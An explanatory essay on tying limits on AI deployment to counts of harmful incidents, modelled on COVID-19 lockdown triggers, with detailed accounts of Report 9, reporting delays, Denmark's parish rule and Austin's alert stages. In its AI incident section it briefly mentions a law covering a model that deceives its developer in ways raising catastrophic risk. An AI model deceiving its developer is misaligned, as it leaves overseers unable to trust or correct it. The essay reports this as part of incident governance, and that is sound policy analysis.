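# Setting limits on AI deployment by incident counts, on the model of epidemic lockdown levels

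## Raising and lowering restrictions by counting cases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tightened restrictions on daily life when cases or hospital admissions rose, and loosened them when the numbers fell. Most used their judgement, week by week. A few set thresholds in advance, so that a given count led to a given level of lockdown.

Limits on an AI system might work in the same way as epidemic lockdown levels. A provider or regulator would count the harmful incidents the system caused, restrict its use when the count passed a set value, and lift the restrictions once the count had come back down. Nobody would have to settle beforehand how dangerous the system was, because the limits would follow the harm observed. Whether this would work depends on how closely AI incidents resemble infections, and on details of the epidemic schemes that are easy to overlook when making the comparison.

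### A thermostat and its four parts

Engineers call this arrangement feedback control, which means repeatedly adjusting an action according to its measured result. The usual example is a household thermostat. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes one set to 65°F when it is 50°F outside. The furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, shuts off, and starts again when the room has cooled slightly below that temperature.

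Thermostat control has four parts. The indicator is what the device measures, here the temperature at one spot on one wall. The target is 65°F. The rule specifies the response for a given indicator and target, and the action is the heat from the furnace. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft textbook, call the simplest rule on-off control, in which the furnace gives full heat whenever the room is below the target and none whenever it is above.

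An indicator can differ from what people care about. A thermostat near a roaring fireplace will shut off the heating and leave someone in the study cold. The same chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap. A company that has to keep its incident count below a limit would be similarly tempted to lower the count without preventing incidents.

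Åström and Murray point out that feedback also starts correcting only after an error has occurred. When heating a house, the error is a chilly half hour, but in an epidemic or an AI deployment, it is harm to people. The alternative, feedforward, acts on a disturbance before it has had any effect. Its nearest AI equivalent is a capability trigger, a rule that imposes limits based on what a model can do, before anyone has counted any harm.

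*Pandemic Policy Design via Feedback* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) describes public health officials who adjusted restrictions according to case numbers or bed occupancy as "implicitly using feedback". Its simulations represent social activity as a single number that policy changes, from 0 for complete distancing to 1 for normal life. This is a large simplification, since nobody knows at the start of an outbreak how much closing restaurants will change the number, but it makes the strictness of a lockdown a quantity that a rule can raise or lower.

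### Growth and the reproduction number

An epidemic left alone feeds its own growth. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below. If R is 2, 100 infected people infect 200, who infect 400, and the fifth round brings 3,200 new infections. If restrictions push R down to 0.8, the fifth round brings about 33. Parlangeli recalls in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops* that during the pandemic, people came to take news reports of an R well above 1 as a sign that restrictions were necessary, and an R near 1 as a sign that some relaxation might be possible.

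The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College London paper widely known as Report 9, assumed an R of 2.4 without restrictions and an average of 6.5 days from one infection to the next. If every round took exactly 6.5 days, the doubling time would be 6.5 × ln 2 / ln 2.4, or about 5.1 days. If cases double every five days, 100 become 6,400 in a month. Cases fall more slowly. At an R of 0.8, the same calculation gives a halving time of about 20 days.

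Because growth compounds, the timing of restrictions matters as well as their strictness. Van Heusden and colleagues simulated three policies with the same average strictness and the same daily case rates at the start and the end. Steady restrictions led to 48,516 infections in total. Relaxing first and tightening later led to 95,174, and tightening first led to 34,821.

### Report 9's on and off triggers

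In Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team concluded that Britain would have to hold infections down until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more. They examined whether Britain could lift the harshest measures for part of that time, and produced the first well-known scheme for switching a COVID-19 lockdown on and off based on case counts.

The team used the weekly number of new COVID-19 cases confirmed in intensive care units as its indicator because testing was most complete for the sickest patients. In their example, social distancing of the whole population and the closure of schools and universities begin when the weekly count reaches a trigger of 100 and end when it falls to a second trigger of 50. Isolation of people with symptoms and quarantine of their households continue throughout. If R is 2.2 before any measures, the distancing and closures are in force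 about two-thirds of the time.

That share depends mostly on the virus. It ranged from 55% to 85% across the simulations with all four measures, and most of the variation came from R, which the team set at values from 2.0 to 2.6. For the count to stay within bounds over many cycles, every rise must be offset by a fall of the same factor. If cases grow twice as fast with the measures off as they shrink with the measures on, the measures have to be on two-thirds of the time, whatever the triggers are.

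The triggers affect the number of deaths much more than the time spent under distancing. With an R of 2.4 and all four measures, switching restrictions on at 100 weekly ICU cases gave 13,000 deaths over two years and a peak of 1,800 occupied ICU beds. Switching them on at 400 gave 39,000 deaths and a peak of 4,900 beds, just inside Britain's surge capacity of about 5,000. The higher trigger tripled the deaths but cut the time under distancing only from 77% to 71%. With no measures at all, the model gave 510,000 deaths.

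These results come from a model, and Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how people would respond to restrictions on this scale. They argued for triggers because of such uncertainty, since measures tied to the case count are more robust to a wrong guess about R than measures of a fixed length.

### Why the two triggers differ

Setting a higher count for imposing restrictions than for lifting them leaves a band in which nothing changes. Engineers call this hysteresis. With a single trigger of 100 admissions a week, schools would close after a week with 101 and reopen after a week with 99, although chance alone moves the count by more than that. In *A network model of Italy shows that intermittent regional strategies can alleviate the COVID-19 epidemic*, a region restricts contact when COVID-19 patients fill 20% of its ICU beds and relaxes the restrictions when they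 fill 10%.

The gap also reflects how much evidence each decision needs. In *When should lockdown be implemented?*, another modelling paper, policymakers may relax restrictions at a lower number of hospital patients than they tightened them at, because they are likely to wait for substantial evidence that the outbreak is under control. In Report 9's model, waiting for a lower count before relaxing reduces deaths. With an on trigger of 100 and an R of 2.4, the model projected 13,000 deaths for an off trigger of 25 and 16,000 for one of 75. The lower off trigger makes each closure longer but doesn't change the share of time spent under distancing.

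A gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering restrictions does not stop the count from overshooting. Hospital figures show the effect of a measure only after two or three weeks, and a delay that long can make the scheme fail. In *Feedback-based policy can help manage COVID-19 more effectively*, engineers at the University of British Columbia warned that an overly aggressive on-off approach could produce unmanageable swings. They preferred intermediate levels of restriction, which Austin, Texas, put into practice with staged alerts.

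Modellers usually set the trigger for starting a lockdown by working backward from the number of hospital beds. *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound* does this for France. If hospitalisations double every 8 to 20 days and policymakers will accept a peak of 4,000 occupied ICU beds, lockdown should start when daily ICU admissions reach 3.0 to 3.7 per million people. If they will accept a peak of 10,000 beds, it can wait until daily admissions reach 7.8 to 9.5 per million.

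### Denmark's automatic rule

Denmark ran an automatic scheme from the spring of 2021. Stoustrup (2023), the control engineer on the government's expert group, describes it in *Controlling a Pandemic*. The rule applied separately to each of 2,158 parishes, which averaged 2,700 people. A parish closed its primary schools, clubs, and cultural and sports activities when three indicators all exceeded their limits at once. Example limits were 400 infectious people per 100,000 inhabitants, 2% of tests positive, and 20 new infections in seven days. The parish reopened after seven consecutive days with at least one indicator back within its limit, so the scheme used a waiting period instead of a lower threshold for reopening.

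The design depended on dividing the country into small areas. In Stoustrup's simulation of a single national switch, delay caused large overshoots and the country was open for only 5% of a five-month period. With a separate switch for each parish, the average citizen lived without restrictions for 91% of that period, because outbreaks in different places did not peak together. Some of that gain is suspect, since heavy infection in individual parishes had also left fewer people for the simulated virus to infect. In Denmark itself, infections rose only slightly as the country reopened, but vaccination was under way in the same months and Danes complied with the rules unusually well. Stoustrup says only that the scheme may have been one factor in the country's low mortality.

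### Counting harm from AI

An AI scheme would need its own indicator, and the natural candidate is the AI incident, an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. This shortens the definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries. The paper's list of harms covers injury and damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of labour or intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

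That covers a very wide range of events. Admissions to intensive care are all roughly similar in gravity, but an AI incident may be a death or a copyright infringement, and a regulator would learn little from a count that adds the two together. Perset and Aranda distinguish a "serious AI incident", which involves death or serious harm, though they let each country decide what is serious. A usable indicator would probably have to count one kind of harm at a time.

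A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A rule that counts near misses can tighten restrictions before anyone is hurt, but definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include them. The OECD paper classes them as "AI hazards", outside the incident count, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events of "near harm". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find a similar split in law. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues also report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

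There is also no agreement on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that reaches many people through one model, counts once or many times. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 5,000 people, that could be recorded as 5,000 incidents or as one, and only the first count would reach a trigger of 100. Public databases add bias because they rely heavily on press reports.

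Incident counts also need a denominator. Dividing incidents by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur (such as miles driven or tasks completed), gives a rate. Suppose a service causes 30 incidents in 10 million tasks one month and 45 in 30 million the next. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen from 3 per million to 1.5. Report 9 could use a raw count because hospitals run out of beds at a fixed number of patients, however large the population. For an AI service, the rate shows whether the product is getting safer and the count shows how much harm it is doing, and anyone writing a rule would have to choose which one determines the restrictions.

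The restrictions available depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can limit or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose files are public, and nobody can recall the copies. Incidents involving those copies can perhaps still be counted, but there is hardly any way to restrict their use.

Hospital capacity is harder to match to anything in AI. Epidemic triggers were based on it because, beyond a certain number of patients, people die for lack of a bed. The closest equivalent in the OECD paper is the "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. But that term describes a catastrophe after it has happened and does not provide a number, like France's 4,000 beds, from which anyone could calculate a trigger.

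The pairings below are therefore a proposal to test against actual cases. The last column gives the condition on which each one rests.

| Epidemic scheme | Proposed AI counterpart | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, or weekly ICU admissions (indicator) | AI incidents of one kind, per million uses | Reports are prompt, and people agree on what counts as one incident |
| Contacts between people | Use of the system (exposure) | Less use means fewer incidents |
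| Reproduction number and doubling time | Growth in the incident rate; no accepted equivalent of R | Incidents grow steadily enough for a past count to predict the next one |
| Lockdown levels | Deployment limits, from caps on use to suspension | The model is hosted, and users do not simply move to another |
| On and off triggers | A higher incident rate for tightening, a lower one for loosening | Incidents are common enough to tell a real change from chance |
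| Parish or region | A single product, customer group or type of task | Failures in one do not appear in all of them at once |
| Hospital capacity | No obvious match | Someone chooses a tolerable level of harm and defends it |

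## Delay: whether daily test reports can steer an outbreak

In 2020, health officials saw the epidemic as it had been a week or two earlier, because people take days to develop symptoms, get a test and appear in a report. Officials then needed more days to choose a measure and put it into force. When an outbreak doubles every few days, the total delay between a change in the outbreak and a response taking effect largely determines which kinds of control can work.

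*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) examines two ways for a government to use the reports. Imposing one strong lockdown when cases reach a threshold can succeed despite the delay, though cases then peak far above the threshold. Adjusting restrictions continually to hold infections at a tolerable level fails unless the outbreak is growing very slowly.

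### The model and its delay

The model treats restrictions as a single number u, from 0 for normal life to 1 for no contact at all. Without restrictions, each infected person infects β others a day, and infected people stop being infectious at a rate of γ a day. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone can still catch the virus. In simplified form, the number of infected people, I, then changes according to

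dI/dt = [β(1 − u) − γ] I

The expression in brackets is the growth rate, λ. If β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1, λ is 0.15 with no restrictions, so infections grow by 15% a day. They stop growing when u reaches 0.6. Choosing u would be easy if officials could see the current value of I, but the reports they have at time t give its value at time t − τ, where τ is the delay in days.

Casella fitted the model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK and found that reports lagged infections by 9 to 12 days. Deciding on a measure and carrying it out added 2 to 4 days, for a total delay of 11 to 16 days.

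In *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020) fitted a related model to US case counts and found a similar measurement delay of 11 days. They note that in mid-March 2020 the number of infected Americans rose from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand within 11 days.

According to *Testing of asymptomatic individuals for fast feedback-control of COVID-19 pandemics*, counts of symptomatic cases, hospital admissions and deaths all trail the epidemic by at least 8 to 12 days, however many tests a country runs. The paper proposes testing people without symptoms, which would find infections sooner.

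### Overshoot after a single lockdown

Casella uses "suppression" for the one-off strong response. When reported active cases reach a threshold, the government imposes a lockdown strict enough to bring R well below 1 and keeps it in place. The lockdown needs no fine-tuning, so old data do harm mainly before it begins. By the day the reports reach the threshold, the real number of infections has been growing unseen for 9 to 12 days, and it keeps growing until the lockdown takes effect. Reported cases then rise for another week or more as the earlier infections are detected.

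Casella put the resulting peak in active cases at about 8 times the trigger value in Italy and 10 times in France. The factor is roughly how much cases grow during the total delay, or 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. A factor of 8 is three doublings, which over a total delay of 13 days would mean cases doubling about every four days.

A government that knows this factor can allow for it. If hospitals could cope with 80,000 active cases and the overshoot is a factor of 8, the lockdown should start at 10,000. The French trigger calculated from hospital beds made a similar allowance. But the allowance depends heavily on the estimate of growth. If cases doubled every three days instead of every four and a third, they would multiply by 20 in the same 13 days, and would reach 200,000 despite a lockdown starting at 10,000.

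In *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland*, Abernethy and Glass (2022) simulated lockdowns that began 0 to 20 days after the number of hospital inpatients reached a trigger. The mildest lockdown cut transmission by 25% for 15 days and the strictest by 75% for 60 days. The timing of a lockdown affected peak hospital occupancy more than its strictness did, though strictness usually had the larger effect on total deaths. A late but severe lockdown may therefore save many lives and still leave hospitals overwhelmed for some weeks.

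### The condition for continuous steering

Casella's second strategy is mitigation. The government lets the virus circulate at a level that hospitals can manage, tightening restrictions a little when reports rise above that level and loosening them a little when reports fall below it. This works much more like a thermostat than the first strategy does, and it is much more sensitive to delay.

A simple rule shows why. Suppose infections are a small amount x above the intended path. Left alone, the excess grows at the rate λ, like the rest of the outbreak. The government tightens restrictions in proportion to the excess in the latest reports, which is the excess of τ days ago. If k is the strength of the response, then

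dx/dt = λ x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The response has to outpace the growth, so k must be larger than λ. But if k is too large, the strong response to an old report continues after the real excess has gone and pushes infections well below the intended path. The reports show this fall only after another delay, so the government loosens restrictions late and infections rise above the path again. If k is above a certain ceiling, each swing is bigger than the one before.

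A longer delay τ lowers the upper limit on k but leaves the lower limit unchanged, because the lower limit depends only on the growth rate λ. Once λ times τ reaches 1, the two limits meet and no value of k works.

In practice the scheme would fail well before then, because nobody knows exactly how much a measure will reduce infections. When λτ is 0.8, the strongest workable response is only about 1.4 times the weakest, so a modest error in estimating the effect of closing restaurants would put k outside the range. When λτ is 0.5, the ratio is about 2.5.

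Casella used results on the limits of linear control to set a stricter condition:

growth rate × total delay < 0.156

For the simple rule above, the strongest workable response at this value is about nine times the weakest. A government aiming for the middle of that range could misjudge the strength of its measures by a factor of three in either direction and still keep infections under control.

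The condition is easier to use in terms of doubling time. A quantity growing at rate λ doubles in ln 2 / λ, or 0.693 / λ, so the total delay must be less than 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.225 of the doubling time. The same test could apply to incidents from an AI service if their number grew exponentially.

If cases double every five days, officials can steer the outbreak only if the total delay is at most 0.225 × 5, or about 1.1 days. Measurement alone took 9 to 12 days. Decision and execution brought the total to 11 to 16 days, which is 10 to 14 times the limit. With that delay, officials could steer only an outbreak that took at least seven to ten weeks to double.

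Casella also expresses the limit as a reproduction number, R, which must be below about 1.1 for continuous steering to be feasible. The growth rate is R − 1 divided by the average infectious period. If that period is 10 days and the total delay is 15 days, in rounded figures, R − 1 must be less than 0.156 × 10 / 15, or about 0.1. Halving the delay would raise the limit on R only to about 1.2. An epidemic with an R of 2.4 would first need permanent measures that removed nearly all of its growth, and daily reports could then guide only small adjustments.

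### Forecasting the present

Casella proved this bound only for linear controllers, which are rules that double the correction when the reported excess doubles. On-off triggers and rules that use a full epidemic model to calculate the response are not linear, so the proof does not rule out that one of them does better.

Molnár and colleagues designed a nonlinear rule of the second kind. It sets a ceiling on the number of infected people and allows less growth as the count approaches it, with none allowed at the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, there are no restrictions. In a simulation of the United States starting on 1 June 2020, the rule kept infections below 200,000 while restrictions eased gradually to zero. In reality, the country relaxed its restrictions in June and had a second wave that summer.

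That simulation gave the rule the current number of infections. To cope with an 11-day delay, Molnár's team add a predictor, which calculates today's infections from the 11-day-old data. If the prediction is exact, the delay no longer matters. Any error affects the scheme's safety, and errors grow quickly over 11 days. The team's fitted values for the United States imply that infections grow about 13% a day without restrictions. If the true figure were 16%, the prediction would be about 28% too low, and a country that seemed comfortably under its ceiling might already have passed it.

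A predictor therefore replaces the problem of delay with the problem of knowing the growth rate. This helps much more when epidemiologists have studied the disease for a year than in the first weeks of a new outbreak, when the growth rate is uncertain and people are changing their behaviour from day to day.

### Switching by the calendar

When a lockdown switches on and off repeatedly, the overshoot happens every time. In *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching*, Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2020) simulated a lockdown that began when 0.2% of the population was infected and ended when the share fell to 0.1%. With up-to-date information, infections moved back and forth between the two thresholds. With data two weeks old, the same rule produced a series of waves that each infected 3% to 5% of the population, around 20 times the 0.2% threshold.

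Their alternative is to time lockdowns by a fixed weekly schedule instead of by the data, for example one normal working day followed by six days of lockdown. If the switching is fast enough, the epidemic behaves almost as if R were constant at its average over the week. In their model, R was about 2.4 on open days and 0.42 in lockdown. One open day a week gives an average of about 0.7, two give just under 1, and three give about 1.3.

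The simulations matched this arithmetic closely. With two open days a week, infections never rose above 0.7% of the population, the level at which the schedule started, but with three they peaked at 13%. The cycle also has to be short. A month-long cycle with the same share of open days has a longer unbroken open period, so infections climb higher before the next closure.

The scheme still uses data, but on a slower timescale. Under a second rule, officials compare infections over the latest period, which lasts at least two weeks, with those over the one before, and add or remove an open day. The schedule starts at full lockdown and changes by one day at a time. In the simulation with two-week periods, it took about ten weeks to settle. Bin and colleagues made the rule slow so that each comparison covers a period longer than the delay. Stale data are also less dangerous here than in Casella's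 mitigation, because the schedule normally keeps the average R below 1, so infections fall while officials wait for the figures.

The drawback is that society is closed for five or six days a week, though businesses at least know which days. With two open days in fourteen, infections stayed under control only if lockdown days cut transmission by about two-thirds or more. The schedule still worked when people catching up on what they had missed mixed 80% more on open days, but it failed when mixing doubled. In that case, the slower rule brought infections back under control by removing open days. These results come from simple models, and the authors say that they are not epidemiologists and that the idea needs testing on better models.

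### Models in which delay does less harm

Franco (2020) found a much milder effect of delay in *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation strategies*. A 7-day delay in information raised the epidemic's peak by less than 10%, and a 14-day delay raised it by 25%. The outbreak in this model initially grows by 15% a day, so a 7-day delay is already nearly seven times Casella's limit.

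The two results are compatible because Franco's model represents a population that becomes more careful as infections rise, but does not hold infections at a target. In the model, R equals 2.5 / (1 + 2i), where i is the share of people infected at that moment. This response is weak, since half the population would have to be infected at once before R fell by half.

Without any response, about 23% of the population would be infected at the peak. The response lowers that to about 16%, or to about 20% with the 14-day delay. Even with no delay, R has fallen only to about 1.9 when the epidemic peaks. Growth stops at that point because nearly half the population has already caught the virus and, in this model, cannot catch it again. Since the epidemic ends for lack of people to infect, repeated waves like those Bin's team found are unlikely, and delay can only make the single large wave somewhat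 larger. Franco tested the delays by simulation and did not prove that the model remains stable with them.

A 25% rise in the peak would still concern a government trying to protect its hospitals, because even without that rise, one person in six is infected at the peak.

*Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) considers a government that aims for a target. In the model, restrictions tighten in proportion to the infections that would have occurred without them, as measured d days earlier. R is exactly 1 when the scheme is on target. The paper proves a limit on the delay d, in a theorem about what happens after a small disturbance.

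Their equation for the disturbance has the same form as the steering equation above but no growth term, because at an R of 1 a small excess neither grows nor shrinks by itself. The strength of the response, k, equals 1 divided by the average infectious period. The disturbance dies away if the delay is shorter than π/2 times the infectious period, and turns into ever larger swings if it is longer. Galante's team assume an 8-day infectious period, which makes the critical delay about 12.6 days.

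At exactly that delay, infections keep rising and falling in a cycle of about 50 days that never dies out, because the response arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Restrictions are tightest when infections have already fallen back to the target, which pushes infections below it, and loosest when infections have climbed back to the target, which lets them rise above it again.

This limit is about 11 times as long as the 1.1 days that Casella's condition allows for a five-day doubling time. Part of the difference arises because Galante's analysis has no growth term, so the excess stays the same size while officials wait for data instead of compounding as it does in Casella's. The excess stays constant only if restrictions exactly cancel the epidemic's growth, which requires knowing how much each measure reduces transmission.

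The rest comes from the safety margin. Casella's figure leaves room for wrong estimates, while the theorem gives the point where the scheme fails even if every estimate is right. The theorem also covers only small disturbances and assumes that the number of people who can still catch the virus is roughly constant.

Even this generous limit falls within the range of real delays, 11 to 16 days. Health agencies also average the data to smooth out random variation, which lowers the limit. Galante and colleagues show that when the rule uses a running average, the longest fixed delay it can tolerate on top of the averaging falls from 12.6 days towards 8 as the smoothing becomes heavier. The models differ on how badly steering fails, but none shows a government with two-week-old data holding a fast outbreak close to a target without either a good forecast or measures that already keep R near or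 below 1.

Galante's team also simulated a rougher scheme, closer to what governments used. It had six alert levels, from green to purple, based on the number of patients in hospital and intensive care. Officials reviewed the level every week and had to keep it for at least three weeks before lowering it. Over three simulated years in a country resembling Italy, this scheme led to 68,700 deaths, compared with 78,800 when restrictions followed hospital occupancy continuously. But the level kept moving up and down between neighbouring steps, which made the economic cost 16% higher if cost rises in proportion to strictness, and almost three times as high if it rises with the cube of strictness.

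## Austin's four alert stages

Austin, Texas, used a system of COVID-19 alert stages from May 2020 until the spring of 2022. The stage depended mainly on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in the metropolitan area, which had about 2.2 million people. Researchers at the University of Texas and several partner institutions calculated triggers by simulation and published their method, so readers can compare the design with what the city did.

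### From one switch to four stages

In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) began with a policy that switched between a lockdown that cut transmission by 90% and a relaxed state that cut it by 40%. Lockdown started when average daily hospital admissions passed a trigger of 80, which rose to 215 in October 2020. It ended when admissions fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the city's surge beds.

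With these triggers, the model projected 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A trigger of 50, picked by hand, would also have protected the hospitals, but would have required more than 150 extra days of lockdown. The aim was to use as little lockdown as possible while keeping hospitals from overflowing, not to minimise deaths. The model projected nearly 3,000 deaths under the best triggers and 81 under an indefinite lockdown.

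Austin wanted intermediate steps to slow the epidemic without closing everything. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the version with four stages. In blue, officials only recommend masks and distancing. Yellow adds a mask mandate and partial limits on indoor dining, orange closes indoor dining, and red is a stay-at-home order. The team estimated the effect of each stage from Austin's hospital data between February and October 2020. In a population with no immunity, they estimated that R would be 2.29 in blue, 1.87 in yellow, 1.45 in orange and 1.02 in red.

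They then searched for the best thresholds:

1. They simulated the epidemic 300 times over the year from October 2020. Chance decides how many people fall ill or recover each day, so every run is different.
2. They applied a candidate set of thresholds to each run. The stage rises when average admissions pass a threshold and drops when they fall below the same threshold, but every stage lasts at least 14 days.
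3. They added up the cost. A day in blue costs 1 unit, and each stricter stage costs ten times as much as the one before, so a day in red costs 1,000.
4. They rejected any set that let demand for intensive care exceed 331 beds in more than 5% of runs, and kept the cheapest of the rest.

The best thresholds in the search were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The orange band is wide because two weeks in red were assumed to cost as much as 140 days in orange. The thresholds therefore favour long periods of moderate restriction over short lockdowns.

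Unlike Report 9, Yang's team used the same threshold to tighten and relax restrictions, and relied on the 14-day minimum to keep the stage from switching back and forth.

### The simulated comparison

Yang and colleagues tested the thresholds on 300 new runs, alongside four other rules. One had only the yellow and red stages. Another protected the area's 1,500 hospital beds for COVID-19 patients instead of its ICU beds. The third came from the French government, and the fourth used reopening criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

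| Rule | Red begins when | Median days in red (90% range) | Chance of exceeding ICU capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | Admissions average over 120 a day | 14 (0–16) | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | Admissions average over 90 a day | 65 (47–78) | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | Admissions average over 200 a day | 0 (0–0) | 20% |
| French | COVID-19 patients fill over 60% of ICU beds | 39 (23–55) | 38% |
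| Harvard | New cases exceed 25 a day per 100,000 people | 42 (28–71) | 0% |

The French rule did worse than the optimised one on both measures. It triggers lockdown only once 199 ICU beds are full, when many more infected people will soon need hospital care. That is too late to protect the ICUs, and the lockdown has to last longer.

The rule based on total hospital beds failed because ICU beds would run out first. About 30% of Austin's COVID-19 inpatients needed intensive care, so the 331 ICU beds would fill when about 1,100 patients were in hospital, with some 400 ordinary beds still free.

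The optimised rule had an advantage in this comparison because the team tuned it on the same model they used to judge it, while the French and Harvard rules were not designed for Austin. The Harvard rule also benefited from the simulation's assumption that testing always found one case in ten, which was not true in any real city.

### Why admissions

Tests found just under 25% of Austin's infections in March 2020 and 70% that December, according to estimates in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022). The Harvard threshold for red, about 550 reported cases a day in a city of Austin's size, would therefore have meant about 2,200 infections a day in March but fewer than 800 in December. Backlogs distorted the count further. On 1 February 2021, the city reported almost 6,000 old cases.

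Death counts are more reliable, but they come too late. A fatal case lasts three weeks on average, and reporting the death adds to the delay.

Hospital admissions lag infections by 11 or 12 days. Case counts would lag less if people got tested at once, but Fox's team expected about the same lag given the usual waits for tests and results. Admissions predicted the strain on hospitals much better than cases did. Their correlation with the number of ICU patients six days later was 0.94, while the highest correlation for cases was 0.68, with ICU patients five days later. Admissions also varied less from day to day.

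That lag rules out Casella's continuous steering, which tries to hold admissions at a target. Austin's scheme instead set the threshold for red low enough that ICU demand could keep rising for a while without reaching the limit.

### What the city did

The city's public chart had five stages, with Stages 3, 4 and 5 matching yellow, orange and red. Its triggers differed from the paper's. In the City of Austin's *COVID-19* (2020) chart of 28 May, they were averages of 5, 20 and 70 admissions, and officials revised them several times.

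Officials followed the first important trigger promptly. The area moved to Stage 4 when the average reached 20.6 on 14 June 2020, and officials issued revised local orders the next day (Austin Monitor, 2020).

On 7 July the average reached 74.9, above the Stage 5 trigger of 70, but the city stayed in Stage 4. Mayor Steve Adler told the television station KVUE that the health authority, Mark Escott, would order Stage 5 "somewhere between 70 and 123". The indicator was in doubt that week because hospitals had been leaving out patients who tested positive only after admission. The wave subsided without the city entering Stage 5.

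Officials were also slow to lower the alert stage. On 19 August the average was 29, below the Stage 4 trigger, which by then was 40. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves away from COVID hospital admissions as key indicator*, Escott kept the area in Stage 4 because he wanted fewer than 5% of tests to be positive before students returned. The area moved to Stage 3 six days later.

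Duque and colleagues had written that triggers "should guide rather than dictate policy". Their example was an outbreak confined to one nursing home, which could push admissions past the trigger without any wider spread. Austin's officials used this discretion much more broadly.

In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang's team recalculated and advised lower triggers for the orange and red stages. The city delayed the announcement until admissions were rising, fearing that a sudden change would undermine public trust. Fox 7 Austin's *Travis County moves up to stage four COVID-19 risk guidelines* (2020) reported that on 19 November Escott set the Stage 4 trigger at 30 and the Stage 5 trigger at 50.

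Austin entered Stage 5 on 23 December with an average of 54.4, according to the local newspaper Community Impact (2020). COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just under the limit of 200. Stage 5 lasted 48 days, more than three times the simulated median, though the simulation had assumed 331 beds and a much higher trigger.

In May 2021 officials changed which patients they counted. They moved to Stage 2 after looking at a "filtered" average that left out patients from outside Travis County, the Austin Monitor (2021) reported. That average may describe the risk to county residents, but patients from elsewhere use the same hospital beds.

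The limit failed that summer, when the Delta variant arrived. Average admissions rose from 9 on 4 July to 67 on 4 August, according to the City of Austin, which then declared Stage 5. Admissions peaked at 83.6 on 11 August, below January's 91. Yet Community Impact (2021) reported that on 17 September, Austin's ICUs held 223 COVID-19 patients, while hospitals had staff for 200. Delta patients stayed in intensive care longer, so hospitals could no longer handle a level of admissions they had just managed in January.

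During the Omicron wave, the city broke the model's rule that each stage last at least 14 days. It declared Stage 4 on 29 December 2021 and Stage 5 eight days later. Waiting 14 days would have delayed Stage 5 until 12 January, a week before average admissions reached a record 129. A minimum stay probably makes sense only for relaxing restrictions, which is how Galante's team used it. In February, KVUE reported that the area was still in Stage 5, although the average had fallen to 42, below the Stage 5 trigger of 50. By then officials were also tracking new cases and the share of positive tests.

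### Forecasts and results

Fox and colleagues' model also produced daily forecasts up to three weeks ahead. Over the first year, 87% to 90% of actual ICU figures fell within ranges meant to contain 95%. The forecasts were furthest off near the two peaks, where they were too high. The team suggest that the forecasts may have changed the outcome, since city leaders publicised the pessimistic projections and tightened restrictions as hospitals filled. The evaluation ended in February 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

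The effect of a stage changed as well. The four-stage model gives orange an R of 1.45 before any immunity. Fox's team estimated an R of only 0.65 on 19 July 2020, when the city was in Stage 4 and Texas had just closed bars and ordered people to wear masks. In the Stage 4 of November and December, R was probably 1 or higher. (Their paper lists most of that July as Stage 5, but officials described the December move as the first, in a release that San Marcos Corridor News' *City Of Austin And Travis County Release COVID-19 Stage 5 Orders* reprinted.)

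Yang and colleagues, including Adler and Escott, report that Travis County had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 in Texas and 120 in Houston's county. These raw death rates do not show how much of the difference came from the alert system.

### The state's orders

The model treats red as an order to stay at home, but Austin had little power to issue one. Texas had already forced the city to relax its first lockdown on 1 May 2020. In October, the executive order announced in *Governor Abbott Issues Executive Order To Open Bars In Qualifying Counties* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2020) overrode any local order that restricted services the state allowed.

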